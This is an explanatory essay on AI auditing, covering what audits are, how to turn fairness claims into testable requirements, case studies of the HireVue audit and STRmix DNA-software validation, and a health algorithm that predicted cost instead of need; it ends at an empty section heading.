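# AI auditing as a governance tool: what audits are for and why they are hard to design

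## What an AI audit is and what it is meant to achieve

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is accountability. The system might rank job applicants, estimate which defendants will reoffend, match faces to police photographs or answer questions as a chatbot. Accountants, academics, journalists, regulators and campaign groups all conduct audits, and they use the word loosely. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) observed that people were calling almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. Four years later, *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that writers were still using "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

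### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable definition: an audit is an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability. Independence means that the assessors work separately from the team that built the system, although both may work for the same company. The target has to be a particular product, model or dataset, preferably one in real use, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. The expectations may be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as precise as a numerical pass mark, and they may concern safety, privacy or whether the system works, as well as bias. Because an audit must aim at accountability, the definition also excludes a paper that compares definitions of fairness in the abstract without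 seeking to hold anyone accountable for a system.

A benchmark run is narrower than an audit. Somebody, often the developer, tests the system on a fixed set of items and reports a score, and there may be no agreement on what score would be too low. An auditor can use that score as evidence. An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of what harm a system might do and to whom. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience at the audit firm BABL AI to argue that an impact assessment may end in a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit has to end in a finding, such as pass or fail, that its readers can act on. A pass may lead to a certificate, which is only as reliable as the audit behind it.

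An audit therefore needs four parts: an expectation, evidence, an independent judgement and a consequence. For a tool that sorts CVs, the expectation might be the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should be less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The evidence is a record of who applied and whom the tool passed on. Collecting it depends on how the firm built the tool and what it wrote down, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls the tool's auditability. Someone who did not build the tool then judges whether the numbers meet the rule. If they do not, the employer repairs the tool, drops it or pays a fine.

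Audits often have no consequences for the party being audited. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) argues that accountability requires a forum with the power to demand information, discuss it with the responsible party, and impose a sanction. Kun's model is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which let four of twenty-five elected barons bring a grievance to the king and let the whole body enforce redress by arms. Birhane and colleagues ask only that an audit aim at accountability. This test is more workable because the effects of a published audit may take years to appear. They reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of journalists, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some audits had led to the change the auditors sought. The word "accountability" appeared in just 14 per cent of the abstracts of audits of products and models.

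Audits often lack independent judgement too. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the components of an AI system work together, reports that most had no external auditor and that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. About two-thirds of these audits were still concepts or proposals, which is probably part of the reason.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

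*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system is being examined. In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the auditee hires a contractor, such as the consultancy ORCAA. In a third-party audit, the auditors have no contract with the auditee, like the ProPublica reporters who examined a score used to predict reoffending. Internal auditors can inspect the code but seldom publish their findings, while third-party auditors publish theirs but usually have no more access to the system than any member of the public.

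Other writers define these categories differently. Birhane and colleagues count hired contractors as "internal" auditors, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the makers of the most capable models, uses "third-party" for independent auditors even if the auditee pays them. The difference matters when a company advertises an audit, because readers can't tell from the term "third-party audit" who paid for it. For example, pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, marketed a study as a third-party audit although it had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

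### Two ancestors

Financial auditing took its modern form in the nineteenth century, when investors were sending money abroad, notably to build American railways. A company prepares its accounts. An outside accountant inspects the company's confidential records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are accurate and whether the company's internal controls work. Investors, who cannot see the records, rely on this opinion.

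The other ancestor is an experiment for detecting discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations but had no civil-rights statute to enforce. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the method to measure discrimination nationally. Two testers, one white and one from a minority, pose as equally qualified home-seekers, ask the same agent about the same advertised property, and separately record what happens.

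Turner, Santos and colleagues ran more than 8,000 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas for *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013). Agents mentioned 11.4 per cent fewer available units to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed Black buyers 17.7 per cent fewer homes. Some differences within a pair are due to chance (the flat may have been let in the two hours between visits), so the researchers subtracted the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the white one. They regard the remainder as a lower bound on discrimination. The tests stop at the first inquiry, so they miss any later discrimination in applications, mortgages and lease terms.

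Researchers studying hiring replaced actors with written applications. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with made-up résumés, varying the apparent race of the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more callbacks. Written applications are cheaper than actors and easier to match, but they capture less of the hiring process. Of the more than 100 such hiring studies that Vecchione and colleagues discuss, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 pointed to substantial further discrimination after the callback.

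Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed doing to internet platforms what the testers had done to landlords. They set out five designs:

- Researchers read the code.
- They ask users what the platform showed them, or collect users' search results with permission.
- They send the platform automated queries and record the answers, which is called scraping.
- They run false accounts by software, known as sock puppets, and vary one trait at a time. This is the closest relative of the paired test.
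- They recruit people to play the testers' part.

Sandvig and colleagues thought using recruited testers was the most promising approach, largely because anyone who used software to impersonate a user risked breaking American computer-misuse law. They expected to learn little from reading code, because nobody can tell how a ranking formula with many variables will behave until they run real data through it. Expert programmers had disagreed publicly about how a published part of Reddit's ranking code worked.

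The move from landlords to platforms also changed the target of audits. Housing studies estimate how common discrimination is across a market without singling out any one landlord, whereas an algorithm audit names a company. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised corporate resistance.

### Where the comparison with financial audits breaks down

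Lawmakers who require AI audits tend to have financial audits in mind, and Lam and colleagues model their procedure on financial auditing. The comparison is useful up to a point. It shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive records without publishing them, and that a profession can owe duties to people other than the clients who pay it.

A financial auditor compares a company's books with long-established accounting standards, but Lam and colleagues found no agreed standards, procedures or official certification bodies for AI audits. An AI auditor may therefore have to decide what "fair" or "accurate enough" means before checking anything. Financial accounts also cover a year that has ended, whereas a developer can change a model the week after its audit. At the start of 2026, nearly all outside assessments of leading models were one-off snapshots, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.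 And while an investor who dislikes an audit opinion can sell the shares, an applicant rejected by a screening tool has probably never heard of its audit and cannot opt out of the tool.

Financial auditing is an imperfect model for AI auditing. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep the client happy. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, whereas auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Accountants call this difference the "expectations gap". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) leaves open how far the practices of finance, medicine and environmental regulation will carry over to AI.

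### What audits are for

Four goals recur in law and research, each meant to address a real harm: fairness between groups, accuracy, correct design and legal compliance. Researchers focus mostly on fairness. Birhane and colleagues found some form of the word "bias" in about a third of the abstracts of product audits.

An AI audit can check whether a system is fair. ProPublica, for example, found that a reoffending score sold by the company Northpointe wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

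An audit can test a system's accuracy. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition service, which matched 28 members to mugshots of other people.

An AI audit can check whether a system is designed correctly. When England's school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that set grades partly from each school's past results. A strong pupil at a historically weak school could therefore get a lower grade because earlier pupils had done badly. The government reversed the policy after protests and a legal challenge.

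Compliance: the UK's data-protection regulator fined TikTok over its handling of children's data, a case that Kun discusses.

A system can meet one of these goals and fail another. It can predict very accurately something that nobody should have asked it to predict, or satisfy the letter of a statute and still treat one group much worse than another. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that a system passed its audit unless they know the audit's goal.

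### The case for audits, and the main doubt

Instead of requiring audits, governments could make companies disclose how their systems work, or write detailed rules for building them. US regulators used disclosure in 1984, when American Airlines ran a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. The system ranked American's own flights first, and the regulators ordered that anyone who asked should receive the ranking criteria. Disclosure suits criteria that a person can read. But modern systems learn their behaviour from data, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that publishing their code or features explains little. Publication can also do harm, because spammers study ranking formulas to beat them. An auditor can test in confidence what a system does and report whether it meets a given standard.

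The main argument for audits over detailed rules is that technology changes faster than agencies can write rules, and agencies often lack the expert staff to keep up. With audits, a government can set the objective and let the developer decide how to meet it. Audits also help buyers avoid duplicate testing, because a hospital and a bank can rely on one shared assessment of the same model.

This case is strongest when audits add to the alternatives rather than replace them, because an auditor needs published claims to verify and a standard to judge by, and somebody has to write both. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that verifying a company's claim achieves very little if the company claims only to have thought about safety before release.

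The main doubt about AI audits is that a company can use a weak one to lend credibility to a system that nobody has properly checked. Critics call this audit washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The German Marshall Fund gives the example of Google, which submitted an outside privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance. During the period it covered, courts were ruling against Google in cases that suggested violations of federal wiretapping law. The assessors had measured the company against its own goals. HireVue, which sells hiring software, had ORCAA audit it, then was criticised for misrepresenting the results and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

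An auditor's candour does not ensure that the company will act on the findings. In 2020, outside auditors led by a former ACLU official delivered a severe 89-page report from a civil-rights audit that Facebook had commissioned. Facebook said it would adopt some of the recommendations but not all, and nothing obliged it to do more.

Defenders answer that these were bad audits, and that publishing the criteria and results would expose them. That is a fair reply in the Google and HireVue cases. It is less convincing for the audits of DNA-interpretation software studied in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which describes how the design of a standard can itself contribute to audit washing. An auditor can meet every written requirement and still produce an audit that falls short of what the standard's creators wanted. These cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is. They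 also suggest testing any audit regime by whether an outsider can find out what the auditor did not examine.

### Counting errors

Most audits of fairness or accuracy depend on one small table. Suppose a welfare office scores 1,000 claimants from 0 to 100 on how likely it is that they were overpaid, and investigates everyone at or above a threshold of 70. In this example, the office has actually overpaid 200 of the 1,000.

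| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 70 or more) | 150 true positives | 100 false positives | 250 |
| Not flagged (score below 70) | 50 false negatives | 700 true negatives | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, is 20 per cent (200 / 1,000). The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, is 12.5 per cent (100 / 800). The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, is 25 per cent (50 / 200). Precision, the share of flagged people who truly have the outcome, is 60 per cent (150 / 250). Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 85 per cent ((150 + 700) / 1,000). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that flagged nobody would be right 80 per cent of the time.

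Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the office raises it to 85, it might flag only 120 people, 100 of them correctly. Precision rises to 83 per cent and the false positive rate drops to 2.5 per cent, but the office misses half of the overpayments. The dispute over the 28 members of Congress was about which threshold to use. Amazon replied that the ACLU should have used the 99 per cent confidence threshold Amazon recommended for public safety, and the ACLU answered that it had used 80 per cent because that was the product's default setting.

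The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the threshold stays at 70 and both error rates stay the same, but the office has overpaid only 40 of the 1,000 people the system is applied to. The system catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the other 960, so precision falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Two groups with different base rates can therefore get very different treatment from the same score.

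The table also requires knowing the truth about all 1,000 people, including the 750 the office never investigated. In a real audit, that information is often the hardest to get.

### The main audit laws

Illinois and California have rules of their own on who does the auditing. The laws that come up most often are these:

- 2021: New York City passed Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, which requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools.
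- 2022: the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms.
- 2024: the European Union adopted the AI Act, which requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's own requirements, for high-risk systems.

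## Turning a purpose into requirements an auditor can test

A client who asks for "an audit" of a hiring tool leaves almost every decision to the auditor. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* lists some of the choices. The auditor can examine one model, many models of one type or a random sample. She can run her own statistics on the company's data or accept the company's figures, and she can publish all, some or none of the results. Two auditors could choose differently on every point and both truthfully say they had audited the tool.

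An auditor can start testing once somebody has written a claim that evidence could prove false. A complete claim specifies the version of the system, the decision it is used for, the population it is used on, the criterion it meets, the pass mark, and the supporting evidence. Bogen recommends that auditors disclose which version they examined and set the acceptable range of results before they run the test. An auditor who picks the pass mark afterwards can usually find one that the system meets.

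### From "the tool is fair" to a claim

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its screening software is fair. "Fair" could mean that the software passes similar shares of men and women, or that it makes equally few mistakes about them, and each meaning requires a different test. If the employer chooses pass rates, it can apply the four-fifths rule from US federal hiring guidelines. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the report of the HireVue audit, explains how HireVue applies this rule to its own products. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93. HireVue treats a ratio above 0.8 as no evidence of a difference large enough to matter, provided there are at least 400 candidates overall and 50 in each group. It also runs a significance test to see whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. HireVue does not release an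 assessment that fails both tests. If the results are mixed or inconclusive, it advises customers not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone.

This gives the employer a measure, a pass mark and a minimum sample, but nobody has yet said what "passing" means. In the use that ORCAA audited, the software ranked the candidates. Those at the top went on to an in-person interview, those at the bottom got a rejection, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. Here are some invented results for 400 men and 300 women:

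| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent straight to interview | 100 (25%) | 45 (15%) | 0.60 |
| Not rejected by the software | 320 (80%) | 210 (70%) | 0.88 |

If passing means an immediate interview, the tool fails badly. If it means escaping automatic rejection, the same tool clears 0.8 with the same candidates. (It would still fail the significance test, because chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap among 700 people.)

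The population needs the same care. HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, so a ratio based only on the people who finished could hide a problem. A usable claim might therefore read:

> When version 3.2 of the screening model is used to send applicants for graduate sales jobs straight to interview, it selects every sex and ethnic group at no less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. These rates count everyone who started the assessment between January and June, and come from the employer's own logs of at least 400 applicants, with at least 50 in each group.

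Anyone with the logs can check that requirement, but it is a much narrower claim than "the tool is fair". It leaves out disabled applicants, because vendors seldom hold data on disability, and a tool could meet the requirement while picking poor salespeople.

### How the purpose changes the design

The employer in this example was checking a legal standard. In a compliance audit, the law sets the criterion, and the auditor collects evidence that a regulator or a claimant could rely on. This is difficult when lawmakers don't specify what counts as passing. Auditors of large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act must reach one of three conclusions, "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", but Bogen notes that there are no concrete expectations for how a platform should address a specific risk. The EU AI Act is similarly unspecific, requiring high-risk systems to have an "appropriate"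 level of accuracy.

When an audit is meant to verify a maker's claim, the maker supplies the criterion and often the evidence. Brookings therefore advises auditors not to assume good faith, and to check the data and code they receive for manipulation. Although their funding drew objections, the researchers who studied pymetrics took some similar precautions. They examined seven models, picked some at random from recent clients, and did not tell the company what the examination would involve. They also generated artificial data to stress-test the code.

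A search for unknown harms needs a much looser design, because nobody can set a pass mark for a problem that nobody has noticed. Bogen illustrates the difference with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A company looking for new harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to explore realistic situations, while one checking a particular safeguard may do better with specialists who follow a protocol and an agreed definition of failure. Open-ended work can also reveal things that a score would miss. When developers and social scientists studied an AI system as a hospital was adopting it, they learned how much depended on the nurses who interpreted its recommendations and passed them on. But outsiders can't easily tell whether such a search was thorough, and a company that runs its own can avoid the topics that would embarrass it most.

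A buyer choosing between products needs to compare them. Vendors of hiring software all make strong claims about unbiased models, as Brookings notes, so a certificate from each would not help much. The buyer would learn more from running the same test on every product, preferably with its own applicants, and may care more about which product does best than about whether each one passes.

An audit can serve several of these purposes if auditors take them in a sensible order. They can explore first and then turn what they find into claims to test. Bogen warns that moving to a specific metric too early can obscure important concerns.

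### Choosing the target

The auditor also has to decide how much of the system to examine. In HireVue's case, the model is the software that turns a candidate's answers into scores. The product also includes the games, instructions and filters around the model. A deployment is the product as used by one employer, with that employer's applicants, cut-off scores and human reviewers. The auditor could also examine the procedures that the organisation behind all of these uses to build and test models.

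A narrow target produces a clear finding but may exclude the part of the system that causes harm. HireVue's software set aside about 5 per cent of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". An audit of the scoring model alone would have missed this, because the software removed those answers before the model scored them. HireVue now has the model score short answers too, which closed the gap in the rate of human review. ORCAA does not report whether these candidates ended up better or worse off.

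Auditing the organisation makes sense when a vendor builds a separate model for each client and nobody could test them all. The auditor then checks whether the company tests its models properly before release. Proposals for auditing the developers of frontier AI models take a similar approach. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a bad model. For hiring vendors, Brookings suggests the compromise of testing a random sample of models from each type or job category.

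### What the HireVue audit covered

ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020. It interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and asked each how the software could fail and what that would mean for them. It mapped the answers onto a grid, agreed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing, and listed remedies.

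ORCAA audited one product, HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career applicants, which score people on eight competencies such as adaptability. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients. It considered only whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, not whether high scorers go on to do the job well.

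This was a reasonable way to search for unknown harms, and it exposed the problem with short answers. But HireVue announced the audit as something closer to a verification. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and described the audited product as "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned in its report that the use case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a story in the human-resources trade press, repeated the favourable conclusion.

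The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) then reported that ORCAA had not looked at technical details such as the code or the training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, replied that the company had not limited the auditors' access in any way. She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case and on how the software affected people, and that the use case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. HireVue also pointed out that its press release had specified the use case. In *Industry leadership* (2021), a post on the company's website, Zuloaga wrote that HireVue had also hired outside auditors to examine its organisational psychology and the delivery of its assessments.

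HireVue's reply is fair about access and the choice of a single product, but it does not justify the word "representative". ORCAA shares some responsibility, because it put a sweeping verdict in a report that relied on interviews, documents and HireVue's own account of its progress on the remedies. The report gives the pass mark of 0.8 but no impact ratio for any actual assessment. Brookings suggests that under a clear set of standards the exercise might count as a case study or a review instead of an audit.

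### A standard for DNA software

ORCAA had few standards to work from. American forensic laboratories have a written standard for checking the software they use to analyse DNA, but its history shows that a standard can leave the same gaps.

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people, sometimes in tiny or degraded amounts. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's profile fits such a mixture. One of the two leading programs, STRmix, was in use at 91 American laboratories by March 2025, and its makers counted more than 690,000 cases worldwide. Its output is a likelihood ratio:

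likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed / probability of the DNA results if the suspect did not

For a three-person mixture, the software might compare "the suspect and two unknown people" with "three unknown people". A ratio of 1,000 means the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed, which is not the same as odds of a thousand to one that he did. A ratio below 1 is evidence that he did not contribute. The analyst has to enter the number of contributors, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio a lot.

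Each laboratory must test the software itself before using it on real cases. One aim is to establish an operational range, the kinds of DNA sample on which the laboratory has demonstrated acceptable performance. This range is the population in a testable claim, as described above. The factors that matter most are the number of contributors, the proportions in which their DNA is mixed and the total amount of DNA. In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, US federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had validated. In *US v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

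The Academy Standards Board's *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020), usually called ASB 018, sets the requirements for this testing. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, the tests must establish the range of DNA profiles on which a program "may be used effectively".

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examined whether the standard secures that result. It treated five public validation reports on STRmix as audits, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. It took every statement containing the word "shall" as a requirement, gave any ambiguous wording its most permissive reading, and looked in each report for a passage that would satisfy each requirement. It then compared the laboratories' practices with the standard's aims at five stages: scope, choice of criteria, testing, judgement and reporting. The stages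 come from *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which based its scheme on 390 audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners.

All five audits could pass as compliant, yet there were gaps at every stage:

- Scope: Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. When New York used its analysts' estimates in 2021, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some true contributors received ratios that wrongly excluded them.
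- Criteria: Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had never written down what it expected.
- Testing: to see how much the ratio varies between repeated runs, Maryland used a single four-person sample. New York used eight samples in 2021.
- Judgement: an earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any type of sample.
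- Reporting: the laboratories often described their samples only as "varying" in the amount of DNA or in the proportions of the mixture, so an outsider could not tell what range they had covered.

### How vague wording lets this happen

The researchers' permissive readings show how little a laboratory may have to do:

| Wording in ASB 018 | Least that could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report deals with each one |
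| "consider" the effect of over- and underestimating the number of contributors | Some part of the report looks at an effect on the software's behaviour |
| include "evaluating" user inputs that vary from run to run | One experiment changes an input |
| perform "sufficient" studies to address variability | The laboratory tests two samples that differ in some relevant way |

The standard also covers accuracy and user inputs in separate requirements, so a laboratory can meet both without measuring how often a wrong input produces a wrong answer. It requires test samples to represent the range of casework the laboratory intends to analyse, but does not require the laboratory to write that range down.

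The drafters were warned of this during public consultation, when one commenter wrote that laboratories could fulfil the draft with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The Academy Standards Board replied that the comment was "non-actionable" because it gave no specifics. Other commenters gave specifics. One asked for an explicit breakdown of how laboratories should test different numbers of contributors, and the board answered that further detail would be too prescriptive. In a second round in late 2018, the board agreed to change "should" to "shall" in the clause on the number of contributors. The published clause therefore states that studies "shall also consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, a requirement that is compulsory but very vague.

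The board made a serious argument that no single minimum number of samples would suit every laboratory, because the right number depends on the DNA test, the settings and the kinds of sample. One laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures, find that the software handles them badly and decide never to interpret them. Another that intends to interpret them needs a large set. A fixed minimum would waste the first laboratory's time and might be too low for the second. But the commenter who asked for a minimum had also proposed an alternative, a rule on how a laboratory must determine whether its sample is sufficient, and the board did not address it in its reply.

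*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends much the same solution. A standard can let the laboratory set the pass mark but require one that the software could fail. For example, a laboratory might commit in advance to the claim that this version of STRmix will give true contributors a ratio above 1 in at least 95 of 100 tests on three-person mixtures when the laboratory's own analysts estimate the number of contributors. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If the software missed that mark, the laboratory would not use it on such mixtures.

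The researchers also want standards to specify who does each task. Colorado's report opens with a memo indicating that an outside organisation, apparently the software's developer, submitted the summary and data for the laboratory's audit. Finally, the researchers recommend that people from outside the laboratories help draft the standards, such as defence lawyers, who have less reason to want flexibility.

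The researchers found only five of the roughly 100 such reports they estimate exist. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. The researchers chose the most permissive reading, so they have shown what the wording allows, but an accreditation body might read it more strictly. The study also does not show that STRmix has given wrong answers in any particular trial. But the laboratories apparently carried out four of the five audits without following ASB 018, and all four could still be said to comply, which suggests that the standard requires little beyond existing practice. The board began revising the standard in September 2025, according to the *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025), a forensic standards newsletter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

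## Checking whether the system was designed to predict the right thing

A system can pass a proper test of a precise requirement and still do harm because the requirement concerned the wrong quantity. Software learns to predict recorded quantities, such as costs, arrests or supervisors' ratings. Its users usually care about something the data doesn't record directly, such as illness, crime or good work. The recorded quantity is then a proxy for the one that matters. A design audit checks whether the proxy is good enough for the decision that depends on it.

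### Construct validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to AI systems. They distinguish validity from reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results at different times. They give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whose school district rated him with a model based on his pupils' test scores. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the measure was unreliable. If he had got 6 every year, the measure would have been reliable, but it might still have had little to do with his teaching. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that nobody should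 use an invalid measure, however reliable or convenient it is.

Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into questions. Do the results look plausible? Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? Does it agree with other measures people have good reason to trust? Does it track something it shouldn't, such as race? Does it predict things that should be related to the construct? What happens when people act on the measure?

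A score can agree with other measures and still be wrong. The reoffending score that ProPublica examined counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with rival scores that also rely on arrests, but false arrests and undetected crimes would distort all of them.

### What the auditor asks

The auditor starts with the decision, because it determines what the score ought to predict. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, call the quantity that would best inform the decision the "ideal target" and the variable that the software predicts the "actual target". Finding the actual target can take some digging. In the playbook's example, a team leader explains that the team's "risk engine" predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional materials reveal that it predicts next year's medical spending.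 The playbook lists other mismatches from health care:

| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the gap may be unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating, plus the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Prediction of missed appointments | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
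| Prediction of new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurance |

The auditor next examines the training labels, which are the recorded examples of the target from which the software learns. The auditor asks who recorded them, for what purpose, and whether they are equally accurate for everyone. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that defines an employee's quality as their average salary over the past three years. This tool would rate people as worse workers if a previous employer had underpaid them.

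The inputs, the facts the software receives about each person, need a similar check. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received within a rolling one-month period. A claimant who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 in one month. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by checking whether the result changed with the start date of the period.

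Finally, the auditor asks what harm each kind of mistake does. In emergency triage, an unnecessary early assessment wastes a few minutes, whereas a missed critical condition may kill, so the auditor should look hardest at missed cases. In a programme with few places, selecting people who don't need one also does harm, because it leaves fewer places for people who do.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

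American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools.

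They worked with a large academic hospital and obtained scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. From these it predicted total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital, however, wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. The researchers therefore tested whether patients with the same score were equally ill:

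average illness of Black patients at score s = average illness of white patients at score s

They measured illness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

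An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the software, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, although everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest reasons including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap, software that predicted spending accurately would tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

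The researchers simulated the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th-percentile line with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This rise is often taken as the effect of changing the target, but the simulation used each patient's recorded illness, which a real model would have to predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, and those results are a better guide to what a vendor could achieve:

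| Target of the new model | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all spending in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money.

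Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band. Chance could easily explain that difference.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried having the system predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build a better version for a future release. The reduction comes from an experiment on existing records, so it does not show that any additional patient received care.

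The researchers' own measure of need was imperfect too. A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which two of the researchers helped write, therefore recommends comparing the score with several measures of need. It reports that a wrong target was by far the most common cause of bias in its authors' work with dozens of organisations. Those organisations were not a random sample, but the claim is a good reason to check the target first.

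### Wrong targets, tools that don't work and software errors

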